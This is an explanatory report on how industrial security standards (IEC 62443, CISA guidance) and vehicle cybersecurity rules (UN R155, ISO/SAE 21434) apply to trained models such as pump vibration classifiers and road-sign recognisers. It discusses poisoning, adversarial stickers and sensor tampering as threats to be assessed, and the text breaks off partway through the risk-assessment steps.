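# Security Certification and Field Correction of Machine-Learning Components in Industrial Control Systems and Vehicles

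## What are learned components, and what do certification and field correction mean for them?

A learned component is a part of a system that consists of a model trained on data and the code that supplies the model's inputs and runs it. Factories, utilities and vehicles contain a growing number of them. Some detect failing bearings by sound or adjust the flow of a chemical process, while others recognise road signs and detect pedestrians.

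The rules for such equipment have two broad requirements. Before the equipment goes into use, someone must establish through certification or official approval that it is secure and safe enough. Afterwards, someone must be able to remove or contain any faults found, which is called field correction and can be an update, a changed setting, a disabled function or a repair. Both requirements were developed for machines whose designers wrote down what each part should do. Most of the difficulties with certifying and correcting a learned component arise because nobody writes down its behaviour in that way.

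### Learned components in a plant

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property such as pressure. A controller compares the measurement with a target value and works out a response, and an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries it out. The loop repeats in cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes.

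In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that engineers load with instructions for logic, timing, counting and feedback control. An engineer can read the program to find out what the PLC will do when pressure passes a limit. Dangerous processes often also have a safety instrumented system, with sensors, logic and actuators that bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers have traditionally kept this system separate from ordinary control so that if one fails, the other still works, although some modern designs let the two communicate.

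The Purdue model sorts this equipment into levels, from the machinery up to the business offices, and many organisations use it to divide their networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level.

| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Use of machine learning |
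|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supply of measurements for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or help to maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator displays for one process or line | Early detection of equipment faults, with an alert to the operator |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian (a store of past measurements) | Prediction of maintenance needs and advice to operators |
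| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and analytics, often on data exported from the plant |

The agencies name no plants, but makers already sell products for the lower levels, where an error can reach the machinery fastest. The trade magazine Drives & Controls describes a Siemens module for level 1 that plugs into a PLC and runs a trained neural network from an SD card, for example to guide a robot or inspect products. Beckhoff, another controller maker, offers software that runs trained models in real time inside the control program. It recommends the software for closed-loop control, in which the model's output acts on the process.

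At level 2, learned software already runs a core industrial process. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, installed several learned agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they directly control the removal of acid gases. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant and evaluated them before connecting them to the existing control system, whose safety functions it wanted to keep using. It reported using 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5% less power. These are a vendor's initial efficiency figures, and they provide little evidence of how the agents would behave during an attack or an unusual fault. CISA and its partners advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them.

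A pump whose controller contains a vibration classifier is a smaller and clearer example of the same issues. A sensor on the pump records vibration along three axes. Code in the controller cuts the recording into short samples and passes each one to a trained model, which classifies it as normal or abnormal. If abnormal results persist, the PLC stops the motor. A false alarm halts production, and a missed fault can wreck the pump.

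Ney and Wehn (2025), in *ECNN*, built the classifying part of such a device with data from the pump maker KSB. They used 251,025 vibration samples from 108 pumps and tested each model on a pump not in its training data, because KSB wanted to use the method on newly made pumps. KSB required 85% accuracy. A plain neural network reached 73.4%. An adjustable network combined with a simple vibration threshold, with settings chosen for each pump, reached 86.9%. This met KSB's standard for detecting anomalies, but a shutdown is a more demanding use. Ney and Wehn adjusted the settings until the method flagged fewer than 10% of a pump's normal samples. A controller that stopped the motor at every flag would keep stopping healthy pumps, so the rule that turns verdicts into a shutdown matters as much as the model.

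### Learned components in a vehicle

The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) describes the stages into which driving software is commonly divided. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the scene, including lanes, objects and the vehicle's own position. Prediction estimates where other cars and people will move. Planning chooses a path and a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and control turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

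A trained model can perform any of these stages. One network may find pedestrians in a camera image, a second may predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, and a third may rank the paths open to the car. Some developers instead train a single model, called an end-to-end model, to map sensor input directly to driving commands. This can remove the boundaries between stages, where an engineer could check whether the car interpreted the scene incorrectly or interpreted it correctly but selected a poor action.

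Learned components also appear in ordinary human-driven cars. Since 7 July 2026, the EU has required all new cars and vans to have emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Carmakers commonly build such functions on trained image models.

Traffic-sign recognition is a convenient example because everyone knows the right answer. A camera films the road, and a trained model finds the signs and reads the speed limit. The car then warns a driver who goes too fast. The EU has required this function, under the name intelligent speed assistance, in new vehicle types since July 2022 and in all newly registered cars since July 2024. TÜV Nord (2022), a German testing company, describes how the function combines the camera's reading with digital maps. Mobileye, a supplier of these systems, notes that the recogniser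 has to handle permanent and temporary signs across dozens of countries, in all weather, by day and by night, and that drivers can override the function or switch it off. A misread sign therefore produces a wrong warning in most cars today, but it could set the speed of a car without a driver.

### How training produces behaviour

A neural network transforms its input through successive layers of multiplication and addition, with simple fixed operations in between. The multipliers are called weights. *Software implemented fault diagnosis of natural gas pumping unit* (2025) describes a classifier that takes 12 inputs, passes them through layers of 256 and 128 artificial neurons, and produces three outputs for the state of the machine. A network of this shape has about 36,600 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. The classifier labeled 98.7% of an independent test set correctly.

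Training is the search for good values of these numbers. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, state the usual procedure. The developer collects $N$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, and chooses a loss function $L$ that measures how bad a wrong answer is. A computer then looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

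$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for example $i$. Engineers write the search procedure and choose the examples, but the search sets the weights.

Suppose the pump classifier labels a failing bearing as normal. An engineer can step through the program and find nothing wrong with any line, because the same multiplications also produce the correct classifications. The error lies in the combined effect of thousands of weights, none of which represents "bearing" or "fault" in a way a person could look up. CISA and its partners list this opacity among the main risks of AI in plants because it makes errors hard to diagnose and correct.

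Learned components are also specified differently. A tester checks a conventional component against a document that states what it should do, but for a learned component much of that information is in the dataset. *Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Vibration-Based Predictive Maintenance* (2025), for example, describes a pump classifier that has to recognise cavitation, the formation of vapour bubbles in the liquid. Its developers labelled every recording made at a suction pressure below 0.75 bar as "cavitation" because their own pump consistently cavitated below that point. The boundary may be different on another pump, and a model that reproduces its labels perfectly would then be wrong.

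Even road signs, which the law defines, have to be learned from examples. NRSO (2021), the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens, notes that the EU regulation on speed assistance includes a list of the speed-limit signs in each member state. But the list does not show how a bent sign looks at dusk, or one half hidden by a branch. The training images have to show that, and the International Transport Forum observes that it is next to impossible to assemble a dataset with every situation a vehicle will face. In a recital to the regulation, the Commission also encourages member states to place their speed signs correctly so that the systems perform better (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021).

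The dataset also determines what a test result means. Vieira and colleagues examined research on bearing faults, where developers often split recordings from one bearing between the training and test sets. A model can then score well by recognising the individual bearing. In earlier studies that tested on unfamiliar bearings, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60%. Those studies had also trained on fewer bearings, which alone could hurt accuracy, so Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test data. Performance still dropped. They found the same flaw in most of the 18 papers from 2025 that they checked.

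Accuracy can mislead even with a clean test set. If one recording in a hundred comes from a faulty pump, a model that always outputs "normal" is 99% accurate and misses every fault. Anyone assessing the pump classifier needs to know both its false-alarm rate and its missed-fault rate.

### One wrong output, three causes

Suppose the sign recogniser reads a 30 km/h sign as 80. An attacker may have put stickers on the sign to cause this error. Researchers call such a manipulated input an adversarial example. Or a programmer may have made a mistake in the code that crops and resizes the camera image, so that the model receives a distorted picture. Or the sign may be of a temporary type, half covered by snow, that hardly occurs in the training data. The car's log could show the same "80" in all three cases.

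The attack is a security problem, and CISA and its partners define security in terms of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. The snow-covered sign is mainly a performance problem, where performance means how often the component gives the right answer under given conditions. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Any of the three causes can threaten it, depending on what the output controls. For example, a wrong number that is only a nuisance to an attentive driver when it appears on the dashboard becomes a hazard when the speed control of a driverless car uses it.

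The distinction matters in practice because each property has different rules, different remedies and usually different experts. A programmer can fix the cropping code without changing the weights. To handle the snow-covered sign, the maker has to train the model further on new images or limit when the function operates. After an attack, the maker also has to check whether the same stickers would work on every car with that model.

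Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model works incorrectly. A poisoned model may misread an untouched road sign because an attacker altered the training data in the developer's files months earlier. Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions move away from those in the training data, and it needs no attacker. For example, if a plant changes its production process, a pump's normal vibration may change, and the unchanged classifier then becomes less accurate.

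### What a certificate or an approval covers

Security certification is an independent body's finding that a product or a development process meets a stated security standard. The body examines either how a supplier designs, tests and maintains its products (process certification) or a specific version of a product (product certification). Both exist under IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control systems.

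Vehicles are certified differently. The EU and many other countries require type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before sale, and UN rules cover cybersecurity and software updates. Other countries let manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the standards. Authorities can also approve parts of a vehicle. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), an authority can approve a speed-assistance system within a vehicle or as a separate technical unit.

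These instruments establish different things about a learned component. A supplier can deserve its process certificate and still deliver a pump classifier that misses half the faults, because a disciplined developer can still have poor data. A product certificate may confirm that only authorised staff can replace the model file, which protects the weights from tampering but does not show that the model performs well. A type approval of the sign recogniser rests on tests with a selection of signs and conditions. With a conventional component, an assessor can also read the design and reason about cases the tests did not cover. An assessor can learn little from reading weights, so the approval depends more on the tests and the data behind them.

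### Frozen models, learning models and correction in the field

A certificate or approval applies to what somebody examined, so it matters whether a model can change afterwards. A frozen model, such as the network on the Siemens SD card, keeps the weights it had at release until someone installs new ones. Other models learn on site. Rockwell Automation sells a module that sits beside the controller, builds a predictive model from the controller's data and then monitors for anomalies. No laboratory can examine such a model before delivery, because it does not exist yet.

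The pump method of Ney and Wehn is a middle case because its network is frozen but the installer sets a single factor for each pump, using samples of normal operation. The accuracy of their adjustable network was 73.0% with one fixed value for all pumps and 89.4% with the best value for each pump. An assessor who looked only at the weights would miss a setting that determines whether the device meets its requirement.

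The International Transport Forum warns that AI code in a vehicle may reconfigure itself in use and so invalidate the original certification. This is a serious objection to approving a model that keeps learning on the road, but a much weaker one to approving a frozen model. A frozen model changes only when someone issues an update, which is a definite event that a rule can cover.

Field correction of a frozen model does not have to change its weights. The plant can raise the number of abnormal verdicts needed to trigger a shutdown, or switch the classifier off and fall back on a fixed vibration limit. The carmaker can disable the speed warning. CISA and its partners recommend that operators keep control over when AI features are enabled and define thresholds for returning to a system without AI. Such measures limit the effects of the error without correcting the model, and they often remove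 a useful function.

To remove the error, the developer normally has to retrain the component with better data. Retraining can change many weights at once, including those that produced correct answers. The new version may read the snow-covered sign correctly but misread another sign that the old version got right. Engineers call this a regression, and testing only the repaired fault will not reveal it.

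## How does industrial security certification apply to a learned component?

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the IEC 62443 standards, and the International Society of Automation (ISA) develops much of their content. The standards treat a learned component like any other combination of software and data. An evaluator can therefore find out a lot about who may change a model and how the surrounding device handles failure, but very little about whether the model's outputs are correct.

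### The working parts of IEC 62443

A plant that applies the series starts with a risk assessment under part 3-2. Its engineers define the system they want to protect and divide it into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between zones. For example, the controllers of a group of pumps might form one zone, with a conduit to the maintenance department's server. The engineers then estimate what an attacker could do in each zone and set a target security level. Part 3-3 lists what the whole control system must be able to do at each level, and part 4-2 does the same for a single component, such as a controller, a network switch or a software application.

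Part 4-1 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2018) covers the supplier's processes for secure design and coding, testing, defects, patches and the end of the product's life. It applies to the developer and maintainer of a product, not to the integrator or user. If a plant retrains a learned component, such as a pump classifier, on its own recordings, its engineers do part of the developer's work, but the supplier's process certificate does not cover them.

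Parts 3-3 and 4-2 group their technical requirements under seven headings, called foundational requirements. CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a draft European amendment of part 4-2, explains what a component needs under each:

- Identification and authentication control: establishing which person, program or device wants access.
- Use control: enforcing and monitoring what each user may do.
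- System integrity: protecting the component against unauthorised changes.
- Data confidentiality: preventing disclosure of stored and transmitted information.
- Restricted data flow: supporting divided networks and limiting unnecessary traffic.
- Timely response to events: reporting security violations and supplying evidence of them.
- Resource availability: keeping essential functions running during an attack.

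The security level describes the attacker that these protections should withstand. The table shows how the levels affect two requirements of part 4-2.

| Level | Type of attack | Login for people | Protection of software and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse | Every user logs in, possibly under a shared role | The component can detect changes |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means and few resources | Every person has a unique identity | It can also verify where the files came from |
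| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems | Login needs more than one proof of identity | It also reports unauthorised changes automatically |
| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources | As level 3 | As level 3 |

A component certificate states the security level the product can reach. The level a plant achieves also depends on how the product is installed and configured. Neither level measures accuracy, so a pump classifier in a level 3 controller may miss more faults than one in a level 1 controller.

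### How an evaluator reaches a verdict

Part 6-2 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) describes how to evaluate a component against part 4-2. The evaluator may be the vendor, the plant owner or a certification body. Before the evaluation, the supplier must show that it developed the component under part 4-1 at maturity level 3 or higher, which means it applied the process to this product and can produce the evidence.

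The evaluation has two steps. In the first, the evaluator reviews the product's security context (the protection the supplier expects from the surroundings, such as a locked cabinet), the supplier's threat model, and whether the supplier has selected suitable requirements. In the second, the evaluator goes through design documents, user guidelines and test reports. For each requirement, the supplier states whether the component meets it alone or needs help from the surrounding system. Some verdicts require only a "check", which is a simple comparison. Others require the evaluator to "examine" the evidence using expert judgement. If any activity remains inconclusive, the evaluation is either incomplete or failed.

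A supplier would naturally list poisoned training data or false vibration readings in the threat model, and an evaluator who knows machine learning could object if they were missing. Much depends on the evaluator's expertise, because IEC adds no technical requirements in part 6-2 to those in parts 4-1 and 4-2. Evaluating components that the supplier obtains elsewhere also depends on this expertise. An annex gives examples for custom-developed components, commercial products and community open-source software. A pretrained network could fall into any of these categories, but a training dataset fits none of them well.

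IEC does not issue certificates itself. *Comparing ISASecure, IECEE and Proprietary ISA/IEC 62443 Certification Schemes* (Lin, 2026) identifies two main schemes for certification to ISA/IEC 62443, ISA's ISASecure and IEC's IECEE programme. ISASecure's three established certificates cover a supplier's development process under part 4-1, components under part 4-2 and systems under part 3-3. ISASecure's *CSA 100 Certification scheme* states that the component scheme has had four levels since 2018, when ISASecure aligned it with part 4-2. Control Global's *ISA launches security assurance, inspection and certification program* (2025) describes a newer scheme that assesses a whole control system, including the policies and procedures around it.

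Buyers of AI products can easily misread a process certificate. Industry EMEA's *Innodisk Achieves IEC 62443-4-1 Certification* reports that Innodisk, which makes hardware for running AI models on site, obtained one under part 4-1 for development across its full product range. The certificate does not cover the models that customers later run on that hardware.

### The pump classifier under part 4-2

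Suppose a supplier submits the pump controller described earlier, with its model file, the runtime that executes the model, the settings for each pump and the rule that stops the motor. *CIP IEC-62443-4-2 Foundational Requirement-3 Assessment details* (Kumar, Nieddu and Balakumar, 2025) shows what kind of evidence evaluators accept. It describes how the certification company Bureau Veritas assessed CIP, a Linux platform on which makers build industrial devices. CIP is not a learned component, but a maker could run one on it.

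**Software and information integrity.** The controller must be able to check its software, configuration and data for changes. An evaluator can test this by altering a single weight in the model file and seeing whether the controller detects the change. The evaluator should do the same with the settings for each pump and the number of abnormal verdicts that stops the motor, because these also determine what the device does. CIP met this requirement with a program that monitors a configurable set of files. The maker of the final device has to adapt the configuration, and if the maker leaves out the model file, an attacker could change the weights unnoticed.

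Even with a complete set of files, the supplier may unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data, and the file then passes every integrity check. A model that learns on site poses a different problem because its weights change during normal use. The controller cannot simply compare them with a fixed fingerprint, so the supplier needs another way to distinguish legitimate learning from tampering.

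**Input validation.** The controller must validate any input that affects its actions. Validation commonly checks for values outside the permitted range, invalid characters, missing data and entries too long for the memory reserved for them. An evaluator can test the pump controller by sending it a recording with one axis missing, or with text in place of numbers. Bureau Veritas tested CIP by fuzzing, which means sending a device many malformed inputs to see whether it fails. Kumar and colleagues report that CIP passed on four basic network protocols. This is useful evidence that malformed traffic will not crash the device, but the controller would still accept a recording from the wrong pump because its format is correct.

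**Predetermined output.** If the controller cannot maintain normal operation, it must put its outputs into a state chosen in advance. It may cut the power, hold the last good value, apply a fixed value or choose a value based on current conditions. An evaluator can test this by deleting the model file or overloading the processor and observing the motor. CIP's assessment left this requirement to the makers of final devices, who must define the right output for their products. Some pumps can safely stop, but stopping a pump that cools a reactor may be more dangerous than keeping it running.

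The supplier defines what counts as normal operation. A classifier that runs on time but labels a failing bearing as normal still counts as operating normally, so nothing triggers the predetermined output unless the supplier adds a separate plausibility test, such as a fixed vibration limit. Part 4-2 does not prescribe such a test.

**Protected boot.** A controller must verify the firmware, software and configuration data it needs before it uses them. From level 2, it must also verify that they come from the supplier. In CIP's case, the device checks the bootloader and the operating system's kernel, and refuses to start if either is signed with an unauthorised key. An evaluator of the pump controller must determine whether these checks also cover the model, because a model on a removable card, for instance, may load long after the kernel has started. Even checks that cover everything show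 only that the controller started with the version the supplier released.

**Access control.** The controller must identify its users and limit each to permitted actions. An evaluator can test this by logging in as an ordinary operator and trying to replace the model or raise the alarm threshold. At level 4, the component must be able to require two people to approve actions that could seriously affect the process, and a plant could use this for model changes. These controls stop an intruder with no rights, but an authorised engineer can still install a poor model by mistake, and anyone who can touch the pump can change its vibration without logging in.

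Part 4-2 requires logs of security events, including access, errors in requests, configuration changes, and backup and restore operations. Each record needs a time, a source and a result. An evaluator can test this by installing a new model and checking that the log records the change. Part 4-2 does not require a record of the vibration sample behind each verdict, the model's output or its confidence. If the classifier misses a fault, engineers may therefore be unable to reconstruct the error, even if the log shows that nobody tampered with the controller.

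The controller must support backups of its state and recovery to a known secure state. From level 2, it must also verify a backup before restoring it. An evaluator can erase the device, restore it and confirm that the weights and settings match the originals. However, the restored model makes the same errors as before, so if drift has made it inaccurate, recovery restores an authentic but outdated classifier. The backup does not help anyone retrain the model either, because the training data normally stays with the developer.

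### A valid model with misleading measurements

Suppose an intruder puts a soft pad between the vibration sensor and a pump with a failing bearing. The sensor sends weaker readings to the controller on all three axes, at the right rate and within the permitted range. The model file still has a valid signature, the input passes validation, and the classifier returns "normal" on time. The log contains no relevant event because nobody logged in or changed a setting. Every requirement described above is met, but the motor keeps running until the bearing breaks.

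Part 4-2 also requires that, from level 2, a component be able to verify the authenticity of information it receives. This would stop versions of the attack in which the intruder inserts false readings into the network between a digital sensor and the controller. It does not help with the pad, because the genuine sensor correctly measures a vibration that someone has weakened.

A conventional vibration limit has the same weakness, but an engineer can calculate how much damping would bring the vibration below a fixed limit and plan for it. For a neural network, no simple calculation shows which small change in the signal will turn "abnormal" into "normal". Finding such changes requires specialised tests with manipulated inputs, which part 4-2 does not prescribe for trained models.

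Under the series, a supplier whose threat model includes false measurements can add a second sensor of another type or tell the plant to restrict access to the pump. The evaluator then has a documented measure to assess. If the supplier's threat model omits false measurements, the outcome depends on whether the evaluator thinks of the threat.

### When the model runs in the cloud

The pump controller may also send its recordings to a vendor's cloud service and receive verdicts in return. ISA sees the rise of machine learning as one reason for growing demand for cloud computing in automation. Part 1-6 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) covers such arrangements in its guidance for plants on applying the series to the industrial internet of things (networked industrial devices). Much of the series predates the widespread use of these devices, and IEC notes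 that its scope leaves many plant owners unsure where to start.

The main difficulty with a cloud service is that it moves functions out of the zones that the plant controls. A certificate for the pump controller can cover how it sends data and handles replies, but the model runs on the provider's computers. The provider could replace the model without changing a file in the plant, so an integrity check on the controller would not detect the replacement. The connection can also fail or be too slow to trigger a shutdown in time.

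Part 1-6 has a clause on cloud functions that covers risk assessment, the division of responsibilities between customer and provider, and contracts. Its table of contents has no entry on AI. A plant with a cloud-hosted classifier would therefore have to use its contract to require things such as advance notice of a new model version and access to test results. IEC automatically withdraws specifications of this type after four years, and it intends to draw on this one when revising the main standards.

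### The advice of nine security agencies

The guidance that CISA and eight other agencies published in December 2025 is the most detailed official advice on AI in operational technology. Companies including BP, Cisco and Nozomi Networks contributed to the guidance, which is voluntary and has four principles: understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

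Its most important finding for certification is that current international AI standards broadly suit information technology (IT), meaning office and business systems, and are not oriented towards OT. The difference is substantial because a pump controller may have to respond within milliseconds and cannot always restart for maintenance. The agencies add that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that difficulty tracing their decisions can complicate audits. They list three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, on baseline security requirements, their implementation and the data supply chain. They leave operators to evaluate whether such standards suit their plant.

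The agencies warn that language models can produce plausible but false information and conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The pump classifier is a different kind of model and cannot invent a maintenance report, but the agencies also doubt whether AI in general is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently.

The agencies tell operators to demand the following from vendors:

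- a contract with explicit details of the AI features in a product;
- a software bill of materials, and information on the supply chain of the models and where they are hosted;
- notice of any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- a policy on the vendor's use of plant data, including where the data goes, how the vendor protects it and whether it may train models on it;
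- an answer on whether the product can work on site without a continuous connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud;
- conditions under which the operator can switch AI features on and off.

The agencies' demand that operators be told about improper advice goes furthest beyond ordinary security practice. For example, a vendor might discover that its classifier misses cavitation in one type of pump. The vendor may not regard this as a vulnerability, because an attacker has nothing to exploit, but the agencies still want operators to be told.

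A pressure or temperature reading from a plant normally loses its value quickly, but a model trained on such readings may retain information about them for much longer. The agencies therefore advise operators to control who can use the data, and to send data out of the plant network instead of giving an AI service permanent access to that network.

They also recommend monitoring that part 4-2 does not require. Operators should log the inputs and outputs of AI components and give the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Before relying on an alarm, operators should compare how often they expect false alarms with how often real faults occur. If one recording in a thousand comes from a failing pump, and a classifier catches all of these but also flags 10% of normal recordings, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false, and operators will soon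 stop responding to them.

Testing of the AI should begin on dedicated equipment, then move to realistic systems outside production, including real hardware, and only then to the running plant. The agencies also want staff to keep the skills to work without the AI, for instance by checking its output against other sensors or their own senses. The advice is sound, but it leaves most of the work to the operator. A small water utility is unlikely to have people who can test a neural network, and the guidance does not create a certificate the utility could rely on instead.

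### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, with details such as each one's supplier, version and dependencies. When researchers find a flaw in a software library, a plant can search its lists to see which devices contain it. CISA and its partners hold that AI systems are software, so the minimum contents of the list are the same as for any other program.

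For the pump controller, such a list would show the runtime and the libraries it uses. If the supplier also lists the model as a component, the plant can find every controller running a model version that turns out to be faulty. The minimum list does not have to show which recordings the supplier trained the model on, who labelled them or whether the model started from another company's network. If someone later discovers that a public vibration dataset contains poisoned samples, a plant with only the minimum list could not tell which controllers are affected.

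The G7 cybersecurity working group has discussed additional elements for describing AI systems, and the agencies refer operators to its paper. Until such elements become standard, an operator who wants to know a model's origin has to ask for that information in the contract.

### Is the existing series a sound basis?

*Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, a November 2025 position paper from ISA, describes IEC 62443 as a flexible and comprehensive framework for addressing current and future vulnerabilities in control systems. In its announcement of the paper, ISA (2025) also says that such standards play a key role in ensuring that AI systems are transparent, secure and reliable.

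The position paper itself warns that machine learning is not yet mature, is poorly understood, and lacks both clear standards and a "well-established assurance regime". It also lists attacks that it considers new, including data poisoning and the reconstruction of confidential data from a model's outputs. ISA develops the standards and owns a certification business, so it has an interest in their continued use. ISA's claim is convincing for the protection of files, accounts and networks, where part 4-2 has specific and testable requirements. It is less convincing for transparency and reliability, because no requirement in part 4-2 measures them for a trained model.

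Belliardi (2026), secretary of TC 65, the IEC committee responsible for the series, gives a less confident personal assessment in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*. Belliardi argues that AI in manufacturing still has to meet the current standards, but that these assume engineers can reproduce an incident and patch the component that caused it. With machine learning, incidents may not be reproducible, and engineers may have to retrain the whole model on new data. Belliardi thinks security standards for manufacturing systems that rely heavily on AI are more urgent than the corresponding work on functional safety, and further behind.

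Some of these concerns apply more to autonomous agents than to a pump classifier. Belliardi notes that outputs can change even when the inputs are the same, which is true of many language models. A frozen classifier normally gives the same output for the same recording, so an engineer with the original sample can reproduce its error. Logging inputs is therefore especially useful, and a revised part 4-2 could fairly easily close the gap by requiring it.

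In May 2026, TC 65 had a temporary group on AI in industrial automation and a working group on industrial agents, which was preparing a new series, IEC 63718. The committee was also revising parts 3-3, 4-1 and 4-2 of IEC 62443, but none of the IEC 62443 projects that Belliardi listed was about AI. At the same workshop, Casasa (2026), in *Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy*, reported a similar gap at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards cover AI management, risk and data quality but largely lack performance and testing benchmarks for manufacturing.

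The announcement of the newest certification project includes no requirements specific to trained models. In August 2026, ISA (2026) announced that ISASecure and the US National Security Agency (NSA) were developing a stricter certificate for components in national security systems. It will build on the existing component certificate, and the NSA has published six additional technical requirements for smart controllers.

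## What must a vehicle maker show about the security of a learned component?

A carmaker that sells in the EU must obtain a cybersecurity approval, whereas the maker of a pump controller can usually choose whether to seek an IEC 62443 certificate. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the UK's vehicle approval authority (VCA), the requirement has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, with later dates for small series.

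The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, requires the maker to show that it manages security risks systematically and has dealt with the risks of the vehicle in question. R155 sets no minimum for a trained model's resistance to attack, so what the maker has to show about such a model depends largely on the maker's own risk assessment.

### From the company audit to the vehicle approval

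The approval authority first assesses the maker, which must have a cybersecurity management system, meaning a set of processes and responsibilities for handling cyber risks. These processes must cover development and production and continue until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. They include finding and rating risks, testing vehicles, keeping the risk assessment current, and responding to new threats within a reasonable time. VCA audits the system by reviewing it and interviewing the people involved.

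If the system passes the audit, the authority issues a certificate of compliance that lasts at most three years. The authority can check the system again at any time and withdraw the certificate. A maker that loses the certificate may also lose the approvals of the vehicle types that depended on it.

With a valid certificate, the maker can apply for approval of a vehicle type:

1. The maker identifies the critical elements of the vehicle and carries out an "exhaustive" risk assessment. It must consider every threat listed in Annex 5 and any other relevant risk.
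2. It protects the vehicle with proportionate measures and tests whether they work.
3. The authority, or a test organisation acting for it, checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle. The sample focuses on risks that the assessment rated as high.
4. The authority grants or refuses the approval. It must refuse if the maker skipped the risk assessment or did too little testing.

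The maker's own ratings strongly influence the third step, because the authority is less likely to test an attack that the maker rates as low risk.

After approval, the maker must continuously monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and new vulnerabilities, using data and logs from the vehicles. It must report the results at least once a year and confirm that its protective measures still work. This monitoring works best for attacks that leave traces in a computer. A sticker that makes a car misread a road sign may leave no such traces, and the maker will not learn of it unless the car also stores the image or compares its reading with a map.

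Carmakers often buy sign recognition from a supplier, which may hold the training data. Only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain an R155 approval. VCA expects the manufacturer to identify the risks from its suppliers and pass security requirements on to them. The supplier can keep its know-how confidential, but the approval authority must receive enough information to carry out its checks.

China has a parallel standard, GB 44495-2024. According to Audi's *Automotive Security* (2025), it applies to new registrations of already approved vehicle types from 1 January 2028. Audi runs a single management system for the relevant legal requirements on both cybersecurity and software updates.

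### The threat list in Annex 5

Annex 5 groups threats under seven headings: the maker's servers, communication channels, updates, human error, external connections, the vehicle's data and code, and weaknesses in design or parts. It lists protective measures for each threat. The annex does not mention trained models or training data, but several entries describe threats similar to the attacks that matter for the sign recogniser.

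| Attack on the sign recogniser | Closest entry in Annex 5 | Listed measure | Does the measure help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder sends a false model to cars | Compromise of over-the-air update procedures | Secure update procedures | Yes |
| A competitor or attacker copies the weights | Extraction of proprietary software | Access control | Yes |
| A poisoned model arrives in a genuine update | Manipulation of software before the update process | Secure update procedures | No, because the maker itself signs the model |
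| Someone puts stickers on a road sign | Manipulation of information collected by a sensor | Preventing and detecting unauthorised access | No, because nobody gains access to the car |

The annex gives good grounds for applying R155 to the stickers, though a maker might argue that they fall outside the regulation because it defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. The annex's example of a manipulated sensor is a magnet that misleads a sensor on the gearbox. Like the stickers, the magnet involves no hacking. The stickers similarly mislead the camera, although from outside the car.

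Where a listed measure is irrelevant or insufficient, UNECE requires the maker to use another appropriate one. For falsified driving data, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources. Speed-assistance systems that combine the camera with a digital map can already do this, at least for permanent signs. However, a temporary sign at roadworks may be missing from the map, and the car must then select which source to use.

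### The method in ISO/SAE 21434

R155 requires a risk assessment but does not prescribe a method. Makers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, which VCA considers close to R155 in content. The standard's central procedure is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Breier and Hou (2026) describe its steps in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, and these can be applied to a car whose speed control uses the sign recogniser.

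1. **Assets and damage.** The analyst lists what needs protection and what harm could follow. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, divide the attack surface of vehicle vision into data, model and input. For the sign recogniser, these correspond to the training data, the weights and the camera input. The worst damage is the same for all three: the car speeds up to 80 in a 30 zone and hits a pedestrian.
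2. **Threat scenarios.** The analyst describes how each asset could be compromised. An attacker could replace the weights, poison the training data or alter a sign.
3. **Impact.** The standard rates harm to road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) on a scale from negligible to severe. The collision is severe. The rating would be lower for a car that only warns its driver.
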